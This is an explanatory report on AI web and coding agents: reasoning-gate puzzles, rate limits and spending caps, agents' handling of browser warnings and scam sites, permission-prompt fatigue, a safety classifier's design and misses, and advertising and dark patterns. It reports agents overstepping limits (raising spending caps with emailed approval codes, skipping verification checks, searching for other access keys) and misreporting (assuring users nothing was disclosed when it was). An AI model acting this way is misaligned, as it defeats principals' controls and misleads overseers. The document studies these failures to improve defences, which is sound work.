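In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) find proof-of-work insufficient, mainly because attackers with graphics processors or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can solve the puzzles cheaply and in bulk. Some honest agents also handle only text and cannot run the necessary software. The researchers reject fixed delays too, and warn that attackers can get around per-account limits by registering many accounts.

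### Reasoning gates

Every AI agent uses a language model, so Kumar and colleagues designed a puzzle that the model itself has to solve. Each clue has an answer from a field such as physics or sociology, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In one easy example, the answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which gives "isles". Harder puzzles use longer words and more obscure clues.

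The website prepares the puzzles in advance. A program picks words and fields at random, a language model writes the clues, and a check removes unsolvable puzzles. When an agent asks for access, the server sends it several puzzles and admits the agent if it solves enough of them. The server only has to compare two words to check an answer, whereas coding puzzles would require it to run untrusted code and advanced maths problems would need experts to write them.

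Solving the hardest puzzles took far more computation than writing them. OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle, while DeepSeek R1 used 46,000 to reach the correct answer. The researchers give this ratio as 9.2, and the average for models with a reasoning mode was 6.4.

The researchers then tested the gates on people and on complete agents. Some agents used a web page, and others used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents directly to a service.

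| Visitor | Admitted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| Agent with o3-mini, web page | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| Agent with o3, web page | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| Agent with o3-mini, MCP | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| Agent with o3, MCP | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

A reasoning gate is almost a CAPTCHA in reverse, since agents pass and people struggle. Attackers therefore can't hire cheap workers to solve the puzzles, but sites need another way to admit visitors without an agent. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting them log in, which brings back the problem of fake accounts.

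### Whether cheaper models undo the gate

The ratio of 9.2 compares token counts, so it would stay the same if all models became ten times cheaper, but the attacker's bill would fall by 90%. The 46,000 tokens cost 46 cents at $10 per million and 4.6 cents at $1 per million, compared with half a cent or less for a CAPTCHA solution. The site could make up for the price drop by setting ten times as many puzzles, but an honest agent's wait would then grow from 17 seconds to almost three minutes.

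An attacker can also use fewer tokens by choosing a weaker model. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved 37% and used about 400 tokens per puzzle, while the stronger o3 solved 61% but used about 4,500. If the attacker can keep requesting new puzzles, GPT-4o uses about 1,100 tokens per correct answer and o3 about 7,400.

Requiring several correct answers makes guessing less worthwhile. The table extends the researchers' success rates to stricter rules, assuming the puzzles are independent and the attacker can retry without limit.

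| Correct answers required | Tokens per admission, GPT-4o | Tokens per admission, o3 | Share of o3's attempts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1,100 | 7,400 | 61% |
| 4 of 5 | 30,000 | 63,000 | 35% |
| 5 of 5 | 290,000 | 270,000 | 8% |

GPT-4o loses its advantage only when the rule is so strict that o3 fails more than 90% of the time. A site would do better to limit retries, but it would again have to decide whether to count them by address, account or principal. In the test with complete agents, every attempt succeeded, so the gates there were evidently easier to pass.

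Smaller models did worse. GPT-4.1 nano solved 21% of the puzzles, and a small version of Google's Gemma solved 4%. Showing the models many solved examples raised success rates by three to five percentage points. Further training helped some models but made GPT-4o slightly worse. The researchers did not test attackers with large budgets. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may need fewer tokens.

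How well the gate deters copying also depends on how often an agent must pass through it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a service could admit an agent for the rest of its session once it has solved the puzzles. An agent that pays 46 cents to get in and then loads 3,660 pages pays about a hundredth of a cent per page, while an honest agent that needs only ten pages pays 4.6 cents per page. To discourage copying, a site would have to charge by the page or make agents pass a new gate every so often.

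Running the gates costs the website money too. Kumar and colleagues think writing puzzles currently costs too much for small sites, and they expect large companies to offer them as a service. When GPT-4o wrote the puzzles, 46 out of 100 were unsolvable, compared with four for o3-mini and none for o3. The gates also increase energy use on both sides.

### Limits that block honest agents

A rate limit set for human reading speed can make an agent useless to the honest person it works for. Suppose a property site allows a burst of 60 pages and then one page a minute. A family asks its agent to compare 300 flats. The agent loads the first 60 immediately, then needs four hours for the other 240, even though its requests put no strain on the server.

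Agents that run in the cloud can also be blocked because they share IP addresses with other agents. If a company runs 1,000 customers' agents from 20 addresses and each agent reads ten pages an hour, each address sends 500 requests an hour. This looks like a crawler to a site that counts requests by address.

Lù and colleagues note that sites may deny an agent's requests when it uses their programming interface too often in a short period. The agent must then use the ordinary web pages, which can take a lot of server resources, so a strict limit on the programming interface may increase the load it was meant to reduce. They propose separate queues for agents, which would let a site manage agent traffic while keeping enough capacity free for people.

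Lockouts can also backfire when an agent with an outdated password tries it five times in a second and locks its principal out. Websites can avoid some of these problems by using HTTP's standard Retry-After header to tell the agent how long to wait. An honest agent's software can follow the instruction, and an attacker learns little from it.

### Capping the damage

A hard cap limits the total harm instead of the speed. It is a token bucket that never refills, so $r = 0$ and the bound $b + rt$ stays at $b$ no matter how much time passes. If a principal gives an agent a total budget of $200, a misled agent can lose at most $200, whether in one second or over a month. A daily cap of $200 is weaker because the bucket refills every night. If the principal takes a week to notice the fraud, the loss can reach $1,400.

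The cap has to apply to the combined spending of all the principal's agents, because ten agents with separate $200 caps can lose $2,000. The server also has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the next. People rarely pay fast enough to expose a failure to do this, but an agent can submit twenty $50 payments at the same moment. If the server compares each with the budget before recording any of them, all twenty pass and the loss is $1,000.

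A cap also doesn't limit an agent that can raise it. *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers found agents raising the spending caps on cryptocurrency accounts by using approval codes sent by email. The code is supposed to show that a person approved the change, but an agent that can read the email can enter the code itself. Raising a cap should require something the agent can't access, such as a confirmation on the principal's phone.

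Caps work best for harms that add up, such as payments, deleted files or sent emails. They help less when a single item is enough to cause harm. At one of the two companies Perplexity's attacker broke into, the agent found a working access key that someone had deleted from the code but was still in its history. It used that one key to take administrator control of a customer's workspace.

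## Do agents heed warnings and confirmation dialogs?

AI agents miss some warnings because their browsers never show them, and sometimes go ahead even when they recognise a danger. People have a mixed record too, heeding most warnings about dangerous websites but approving almost everything when software keeps asking for permission.

### What people do

When a browser flags a page as possibly dangerous, it shows an interstitial, a full-page warning that appears before the page loads. The visitor can turn back or click through. Some interstitials are for known phishing and malware sites. Others are for problems with a site's certificate, the digital document a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor.

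*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Firefox and Chrome data to study how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings.

| Warning | Share that people clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About 25% |
| Firefox, certificate | About 33% |
| Chrome, certificate | 70% |

WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying the 70% figure meant either that people were ignoring valid warnings or that Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites whose owners forgot to renew the certificate. Clicking through is the right choice on those sites, but it gets people used to dismissing the warnings.

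*Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that Chrome users clicked through a fifth of malware warnings on average, and that their history with a site affected how they responded.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice stand out, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. An agent that reads the accessibility tree gets the same two buttons without most of that visual emphasis.

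### Warnings that never appear

A warning can fail with an agent in four ways. The browser may never show it, it may appear somewhere the agent doesn't read, the agent may read it but give it too little weight, or the agent may treat it as an obstacle to its task.

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents. They sent each one to a harmless test page on Google's Safe Browsing list, which browsers use to identify phishing and malware sites. They also asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a shopping page where one link led to a site with a self-signed certificate, which is issued by the site's operator and not vouched for by any outside authority.

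| Agent | Page on the Safe Browsing list | Site with a self-signed certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Warning | Warning; agent asked its principal |
| Claude for Chrome | Warning | Warning; agent refused to visit |
| ChatGPT Agent | No warning | Site did not load |
| Perplexity Comet | No warning | Warning; agent refused to visit |
| Amazon Nova Act | No warning | Warning; agent refused to visit |
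| Google Project Mariner | No warning | Warning; agent asked its principal |
| Browserbase Director | No warning | No warning; agent visited |
| Browser Use | No warning | Warning; agent visited |

The two Claude agents showed the Safe Browsing warning because they ran in ordinary browsers that show it. The other six agents lacked the warning, even though ordinary Chrome has it. Ukani and colleagues expect that many such gaps arise when developers turn off or modify browser features without understanding what those features protect.

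Perplexity had fixed Comet by December 2025. Amazon and Google were still investigating, OpenAI and Director's developers had dismissed the reports, and Browser Use had not replied. Some of these agents may have changed since.

ChatGPT Agent's handling of bad certificates passes the replacement test because neither a person nor a program can use a site that doesn't load. Safe Browsing could work the same way in an agent's browser, but only for sites on its list. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days.

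Guardio, a company that sells browser security, tested Comet in 2025 on two pages that Safe Browsing had not flagged. Guardio's *Scamlexity* is the source of the fake Walmart shop described in the first section. Guardio ran the shop test "multiple times" but doesn't say how many. Comet refused in some runs and asked the person to complete the checkout in others, so the test shows that a fraudulent purchase can happen but not how often.

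For the other test, Guardio sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, and prompted the person to enter their login details on the fake page. Guardio also doesn't say how many times it ran this test.

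According to Guardio, Safe Browsing was active in Comet during the tests. Safe Browsing had flagged neither page, so no warning appeared, and the tests measured only how cautious Comet was without one. Ukani and colleagues' results suggest that Comet might not have shown a warning even if Safe Browsing had flagged the pages.

### Prompts outside the agent's view

Browsers draw some dialogs, such as the request to use a camera, outside the page. The page's DOM and accessibility tree don't contain these dialogs, so an agent that reads only the page can't see them.

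Ukani and colleagues tested requests for notifications, the webcam, passkeys (a replacement for passwords) and access to stored data. Only Claude Computer Use, Project Mariner and ChatGPT Agent could respond to such prompts. Claude Computer Use controls the whole desktop, so its screenshots include whatever the browser draws around the page.

An agent that misses a permission prompt often does no harm, because the browser typically withholds the permission until someone answers. The agent may just get stuck on a page that requires an answer. When such a page requested permission to send notifications, Project Mariner passed the question to the person it was working for.

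Some developers set an automatic answer to permission requests. Browser Use granted every request for notifications, according to its source code to make the browser harder for sites to identify. ChatGPT Agent and Director refused them all. The developer therefore decides without knowing which site will ask. A fixed refusal is safer for an agent that rarely needs the permission.

An agent can also misread a dialog inside the page. *Building Browser Agents* warns that a text snapshot may not show which elements lie on top, so an agent may click a button behind an open dialog. It is unclear how often this causes an agent to bypass a safety warning.

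### Warnings treated as obstacles

Browser Use, running a Claude Sonnet model, was the only agent in the certificate test that saw the warning and continued. It clicked through to finish comparing shoe prices. Little was at stake on that page, but if the task had involved logging in, someone intercepting the connection could have read the password.

Of the six agents whose browsers showed the certificate warning, three refused to visit the site and two asked their principals. Chrome users did worse in 2013, clicking through 70% of certificate warnings, but that figure includes warnings for sites they knew and had good reason to trust, while the agents faced a single unfamiliar site.

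Coding agents sometimes bypass checks in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose software deployment failed a preliminary check. The agent reran the command with an option that skips verification. Another agent got a login error and began searching files for other access keys. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what its principal would approve.

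Much of a coding agent's work is getting past errors. A failed safety check and a mistyped file name both appear to the model as error messages, and it has to recognize that it should fix and retry only the mistyped name. If the deployment server enforced the check, enforcement would not depend on the model's judgement.

### Recognising a scam and going ahead

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCAMMER4U, a test of whether agents submit personal data to fraudulent sites. The researchers built 91 scam sites and ten harmless ones. They gave each agent the details of a fictional person it was acting for, including a social security number, a payment card and a password. They ran four models in about 7,500 sessions, with four levels of instruction about privacy.

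The table shows the percentage of sessions on the scam sites in which the attacker received this kind of highly sensitive data.

| Instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.0 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| One-line privacy reminder | 36.4 | 47.7 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 62.4 |
| Phishing checklist | 19.1 | 38.9 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
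| Stop and reflect before submitting | 24.0 | 36.1 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 49.4 |

The agents leaked nothing on the harmless sites, which asked for the same information for legitimate reasons, so they evidently did not submit the data to every form that requested it.

Roy and colleagues then used a separate language model to find the sessions in which the agent's reasoning had called the site suspicious. When agents were instructed to stop and reflect, they still sent the data in 35.9% of the sessions where they expressed suspicion, compared with 66.1% of those where they expressed none.

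These figures also show how common suspicion was. If $s$ is the share of sessions in which the agent expressed it, and all three percentages cover the same sessions, then

$$0.359\,s + 0.661\,(1-s) = 0.494$$

which gives $s \approx 0.55$. Agents expressed suspicion in just over half of the sessions, and these sessions account for about 40% of the leaks. A defence that waits for the agent to overlook a scam would miss those cases.

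In the transcripts, the agents often justified continuing by saying they had done enough checks or that the page looked like a real bank's. The text on one form described it as secure. In at least one session, the agent, Llama 4 Scout, wrote "I strongly suspect that this website is a scam" only after it had sent the social security number and card details.

An agent can write that a site is suspicious and still submit the form, because its reasoning and its tool calls are separate outputs. Ordinary agent software carries out any valid request without checking that it agrees with the reasoning. Roy and colleagues recommend using software outside the agent's reasoning to inspect what the agent is about to send. For example, the software could block the agent from sending a card number to any shop that the principal has not approved.

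### What newer models do

*ScamWorld*, from November 2026, tests newer models on 363 rebuilt versions of reported scam sites in 26 languages, along with 53 legitimate sites. Each agent gets an ordinary task, such as booking a rental. On the scam sites, a sign of the fraud appears before the agent can pay or submit anything. Wu and colleagues count the agent as deceived if it takes the final step, whatever it says about the site.

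| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned its principal | Recognised the scam when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% |

Several of these, including Haiku and the Flash models, are their makers' smaller and cheaper models, so the strongest current models may do better.

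Agents went ahead in 28% of scams that involved payments but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The SCAMMER4U agents gave away such details far more often. Newer models may be more careful with them, but the two studies also used different sites and software, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the models have improved.

In 220 of the 492 deceived runs (45%), the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Another paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus.

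The agents' explanations suggest that some mistook the principal's request for consent to the site's terms. In 317 of 354 deceived runs in which the agent expressed some concern, it cited the request as its reason for continuing. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees, although stating a budget did not clearly make them more likely to continue. In most of the runs where agents stopped and warned their principals, they said the request did not authorise the site's terms.

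Someone who asks an agent to book a flat has agreed to pay for the flat, but not to every condition the site might add. Before releasing the payment, software could check the payee, the amount and the main terms against the original request. A spending cap alone would let a $150 deposit through if the budget were $200.

A person reading only the agent's messages may not learn that it had doubts. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in any message. Deceived agents also moved quickly, typically taking the final step within two actions after the sign of fraud appeared. Only 13 of the 492 opened a page with terms, reviews or contact details.

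SCAMMER4U and *ScamWorld* show that agents can discount dangers they have recognised themselves, but neither measured responses to a browser's own warning. Agents might plausibly discount that too, although an explicit warning might influence them more than their own recognition of the danger.

### Why people approve almost everything

If an agent's judgement is unreliable, its software can ask the principal to confirm each action. For a long time, Claude Code did this by default before running commands or changing files. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that people accepted 93% of these prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

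Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic also points out that people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. But they may do so because they prefer a different design, not because they spotted a danger.

In one experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

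Testers also became habituated to the prompts, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition can't explain the whole problem, because testers missed about 83% even early in a session.

People do much better with the malware warnings in *Alice in Warningland* than with permission prompts, probably because the browser shows a warning only when it has found a problem, and the warning identifies the problem. A permission prompt looks much the same for a safe command as for a dangerous one, so the person has to find the danger in a line of code.

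Frequent prompts therefore take a lot of time for each danger they catch. If a share $p$ of commands is dangerous and people reject a share $h$ of those, they have to read

$$\frac{1}{p\,h}$$

prompts on average to stop one. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds. At the early rejection rate of 17%, stopping one dangerous command takes about 5,900 prompts, or eight hours of reading. At 5% it takes 20,000 prompts and nearly 28 hours.

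Many people avoid this work by switching the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Almost half the users of the command-line version have written rules that automatically approve some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which effectively allows almost anything.

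The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the automated alternative. Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Asking less often or blocking by rule

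Fewer confirmation prompts leave people more attention for each one. But something has to determine which actions need a prompt, and a dangerous action that it misses will go ahead without anyone seeing it.

A fixed rule, such as a ban on uploads to outside servers, doesn't depend on anyone's attention. *Building Browser Agents* argues for enforcing such limits in code instead of relying on the model's reasoning. However, a rule covers only what its author anticipated. One that forbids a particular deletion command won't stop a Python script from deleting the same files. Such a rule also blocks legitimate actions, which a person then has to carry out by hand.

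A sandbox isolates the agent from other files and from the network, so it can contain actions that nobody thought to forbid. But Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation.

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these methods. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without asking, and a classifier reviews riskier actions. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval.

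The classifier receives the person's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's reasoning or tool results, so the agent can't persuade it with plausible excuses like those in the SCAMMER4U transcripts.

Anthropic tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown the 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier missed.

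The classifier did less well in an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, missing 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the person had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The *ScamWorld* agents made the same mistake when they paid unexpected fees.

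Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

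Paying closer attention to individual actions won't catch every harmful one. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the package's tests. The command looks routine, but the program it runs could steal all the available data. Willison therefore prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### Could agents do better than people?

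Software can check the hundredth warning as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, while the testers' rate fell by more than two-thirds.

Agents also seem less susceptible to pressure than people. Roy and colleagues compared pairs of scam sites that differed only in whether they used countdown timers and similar cues. The cues had no statistically significant effect on how often agents leaked data, although urgency is one of the most reliable ways to trick people.

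Agents are already good at recognising scams when that is their task. When Wu and colleagues asked the *ScamWorld* agents whether each site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. Meller (2026), of the password-manager company 1Password, cites a similar result from 2024, when GPT-4 detected 99.6% of phishing websites. A direct question makes the task easier because it raises the possibility of fraud.

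A reminder from the principal can have much the same effect. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the request, telling the agent that some websites may be scams and to check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models they tested this way (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash), the warning reduced the average deception rate by 24 percentage points, from about 25% to about 1%. Task completion on legitimate sites also fell by three points.

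Telling the same models that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. They apparently needed a reason to doubt the website more than a reminder of the stakes.

The older models in SCAMMER4U responded less well to instructions. A one-line privacy reminder cut leakage by only ten points, and Llama 4 Scout leaked slightly more with the reminder than without it. Developers can't assume that an instruction that works with one model will protect another.

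Agents could also look up a site's owner or search for complaints about it much faster than a person could, but so far they seem to need prompting. Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs.

Wu and colleagues did not test people on their scam sites, so it is unknown whether agents already do better than people there. Even if they do, thousands of agents running the same model may all fall for the same page, whereas people who click through a warning do so for different reasons. Guardio warns that scammers could keep adjusting a page until it works on a particular model, then use it against everyone whose agent runs that model.

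Using different models for the agent and the check could reduce this risk. On 105 of the *ScamWorld* tasks, different models raised the same main concern, but only some of them went ahead. If the software had held each payment until two models agreed to it, the second model's objection would have stopped some of those payments.

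## Do written disclosures still inform anyone when an agent reads them?

A disclosure gives a person a fact before they make a choice. When an AI agent reads it, the fact may influence the agent's choice without reaching the person it works for. In experiments, agents take some notice of advertising labels, but they often accept extra charges and data sharing that nobody asked for.

The "Sponsored" label on an advertisement is a simple disclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission considers an ad deceptive if it misleads people into believing it is independent or impartial, according to a policy quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires each ad to show that it is an ad, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads for Agents* that both sets of rules assume the user sees the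 label next to the ad.

### From the page to the principal

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel room for about €120 a night. The site lists a room at €115, and the checkout page adds a resort fee of €25 a night. A person booking the room would have the fee on the screen before paying. With an agent, the fee reaches the principal in time only if five things happen:

1. The site states the fee.
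2. The fee appears in the view of the page that the agent receives.
3. The model recognises that the fee matters.
4. The agent mentions it to the principal before paying.
5. The principal reads the message.

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the principal learns about the fee in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of bookings.

Many disclosures are missing from the start. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for ads in the results that servers return to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They found evidence of ads on only 579 of 101,363 open servers. They collected 6,499 ads from 226 of these servers and checked what each ad disclosed.

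| What the ad disclosed | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| Why the server selected it | 5.5% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| A separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission. Some may therefore be results the server would have returned anyway, but the agent still can't tell its principal about an undisclosed commission.

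The second step depends on how far the agent looks as well as which view it has. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested four agents on a copy of a news site, and none scrolled beyond two screens. An agent that works from screenshots and stops after two screens would miss a fee explained at the bottom of a long page.

An agent may not pass on a fact it has access to. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. The shop could cancel only whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep everything. When the researchers made the agent write private reasoning before each step, it left the rule out of its message, and the customer confirmed the cancellation without knowing that the other items would be cancelled too.

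Across five models, additional private reasoning did not reliably lead agents to tell customers more. Inserting the missing facts into failed conversations led the agents to make the right change to the order more often. Instructing agents to disclose such facts also improved their results.

An agent's report can even be false. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that learned something private on one website and then carried out a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose it, but their actions revealed it in 61.1% of sessions, for example when they selected the travel route that matched the user's affiliation. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

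Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding separate fields to MCP results for the label, the advertiser, the reason for selection and the link's destination. The agent's app could then display these fields next to the item, regardless of what the model writes. This would remove the third and fourth steps for ads, but the scheme would still depend on the operator declaring each ad honestly.

### What shopping agents do with a label

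In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels influence an agent's choice. They built a mock online shop showing eight products in two rows of four, and asked agents to pick one to suit a typical person. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, including toothpaste and washing machines. In each version they shuffled positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", the shop's own recommendation.

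The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product $j$ has a utility $U_j$ and the agent picks it with probability

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

A label adds a fixed amount $\beta$ to a product's utility. If the product had a probability $p$ without the label, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" label has a $\beta$ of −0.248, which lowers a product's chance from 10% to 8.0%. The table shows how three changes affect a product that starts at 10%.

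| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. But advertisers also pay for a better position, and position affected two of the models' choices far more than the label did. The study's estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would be equally likely to choose a sponsored product in the top row or an identical unlabelled one directly below it if the sponsored product cost 96% more. The equivalent price premium is 64% for GPT-4.1 and only 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A person who saw only the agent's final choice would not know that an ad had influenced it.

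The effects of position and labels persisted when the agents received a plain list of product data without images. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price and reduced the influence of "Overall Pick". The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have chosen better.

More recent tests also find that presentation affects agents, though the size of the effect depends on the model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. For the models most sensitive to price, being first was worth a price difference of at most 3.2%, but for Amazon's Nova Micro it was worth more than 80%. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on nudges, which are small design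 choices that steer a decision, such as a preselected option. Reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not make the models immune. It helped models resist preselected options, but mainly the flagship ones.

### When the agent's provider sells the ads

The company that runs the agent may also earn money from advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may show labelled ads below its answers to users on the free and Go plans. Google places ads above and below its AI Overviews, and in some markets within them. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

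A label next to an answer is less useful if the advertiser has influenced the answer itself. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicts between the user's interests and those of the company running the chatbot. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in 24% of cases where the comparison was unfavourable to the sponsor.

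Users can counteract some of the bias towards sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. A request of about thirty tokens from the user removed the bias in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. But users won't think to make the request unless they suspect a bias.

Labels may not protect even the people who see them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people choosing e-books, 61.2% picked a sponsored book when an AI assistant promoted it in conversation, compared with 22.4% when it was placed prominently in search results. Adding "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence. It is unclear whether the choice left people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that when participants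 could keep their book or take a dollar instead, their choices did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Dark patterns

Some websites use dark patterns to make disclosures easy to miss. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) defines these as interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into doing something that benefits the site's owner. Examples include a pre-ticked box for paid insurance and a countdown on an offer that never ends.

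In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 dark patterns, 600 on generated websites and 100 on copies of real ones. Each task had an ordinary goal, such as buying a bouquet, and one dark pattern that the agent could avoid. The dark pattern succeeded if the agent did what it was designed to make the agent do, such as buying a vase that the site had added to the order. On versions of the generated sites without dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced those outcomes.

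On the generated sites, the dark patterns succeeded against the six agents in 60 to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. The table shows the results for two of the agents.

| Type of dark pattern | Example | GPT-5 | OpenAI o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item in the cart | 63% | 50% | 55% |
| Urgency | A false countdown | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| Misdirection | A question with a double negative | 51% | 56% | 23% |
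| Social proof | Made-up claims of popularity | 89% | 60% | 18% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is hard to cancel | 96% | 86% | 44% |
| Forced action | An account that appears compulsory but isn't | 65% | 67% | 34% |

People resisted pressure and got past obstacles much better than the agents did. But they missed sneaked-in charges and items about as often as the agents, and a clear disclosure would help most in these cases.

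More reasoning sometimes made the agents more vulnerable. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a small reasoning budget, it dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" and bought a different model. With a larger budget, it closed the pop-up but later took it as a sign that the air fryer might be good, and bought that one. Larger versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL also fell for more dark patterns (73.7% for the largest, 38.5% for the smallest). This may be partly because the smallest version, which completed only 11.7% of its tasks, often failed before it could reach the dark pattern.

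*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), had more encouraging results for pressure tactics. They tested six agents on 16 websites with one dark pattern each, and all six resisted false urgency, social proof and shaming. But the agents rarely recognised the manipulation. They often just took the first reasonable option, which happened not to be the one the site was promoting. How often dark patterns succeed therefore depends heavily on how a test page is built. The high success rates in *DECEPTICON* are not just a product of its generated websites, though, because the dark patterns on copies of real sites succeeded in 55 to 71% of attempts.

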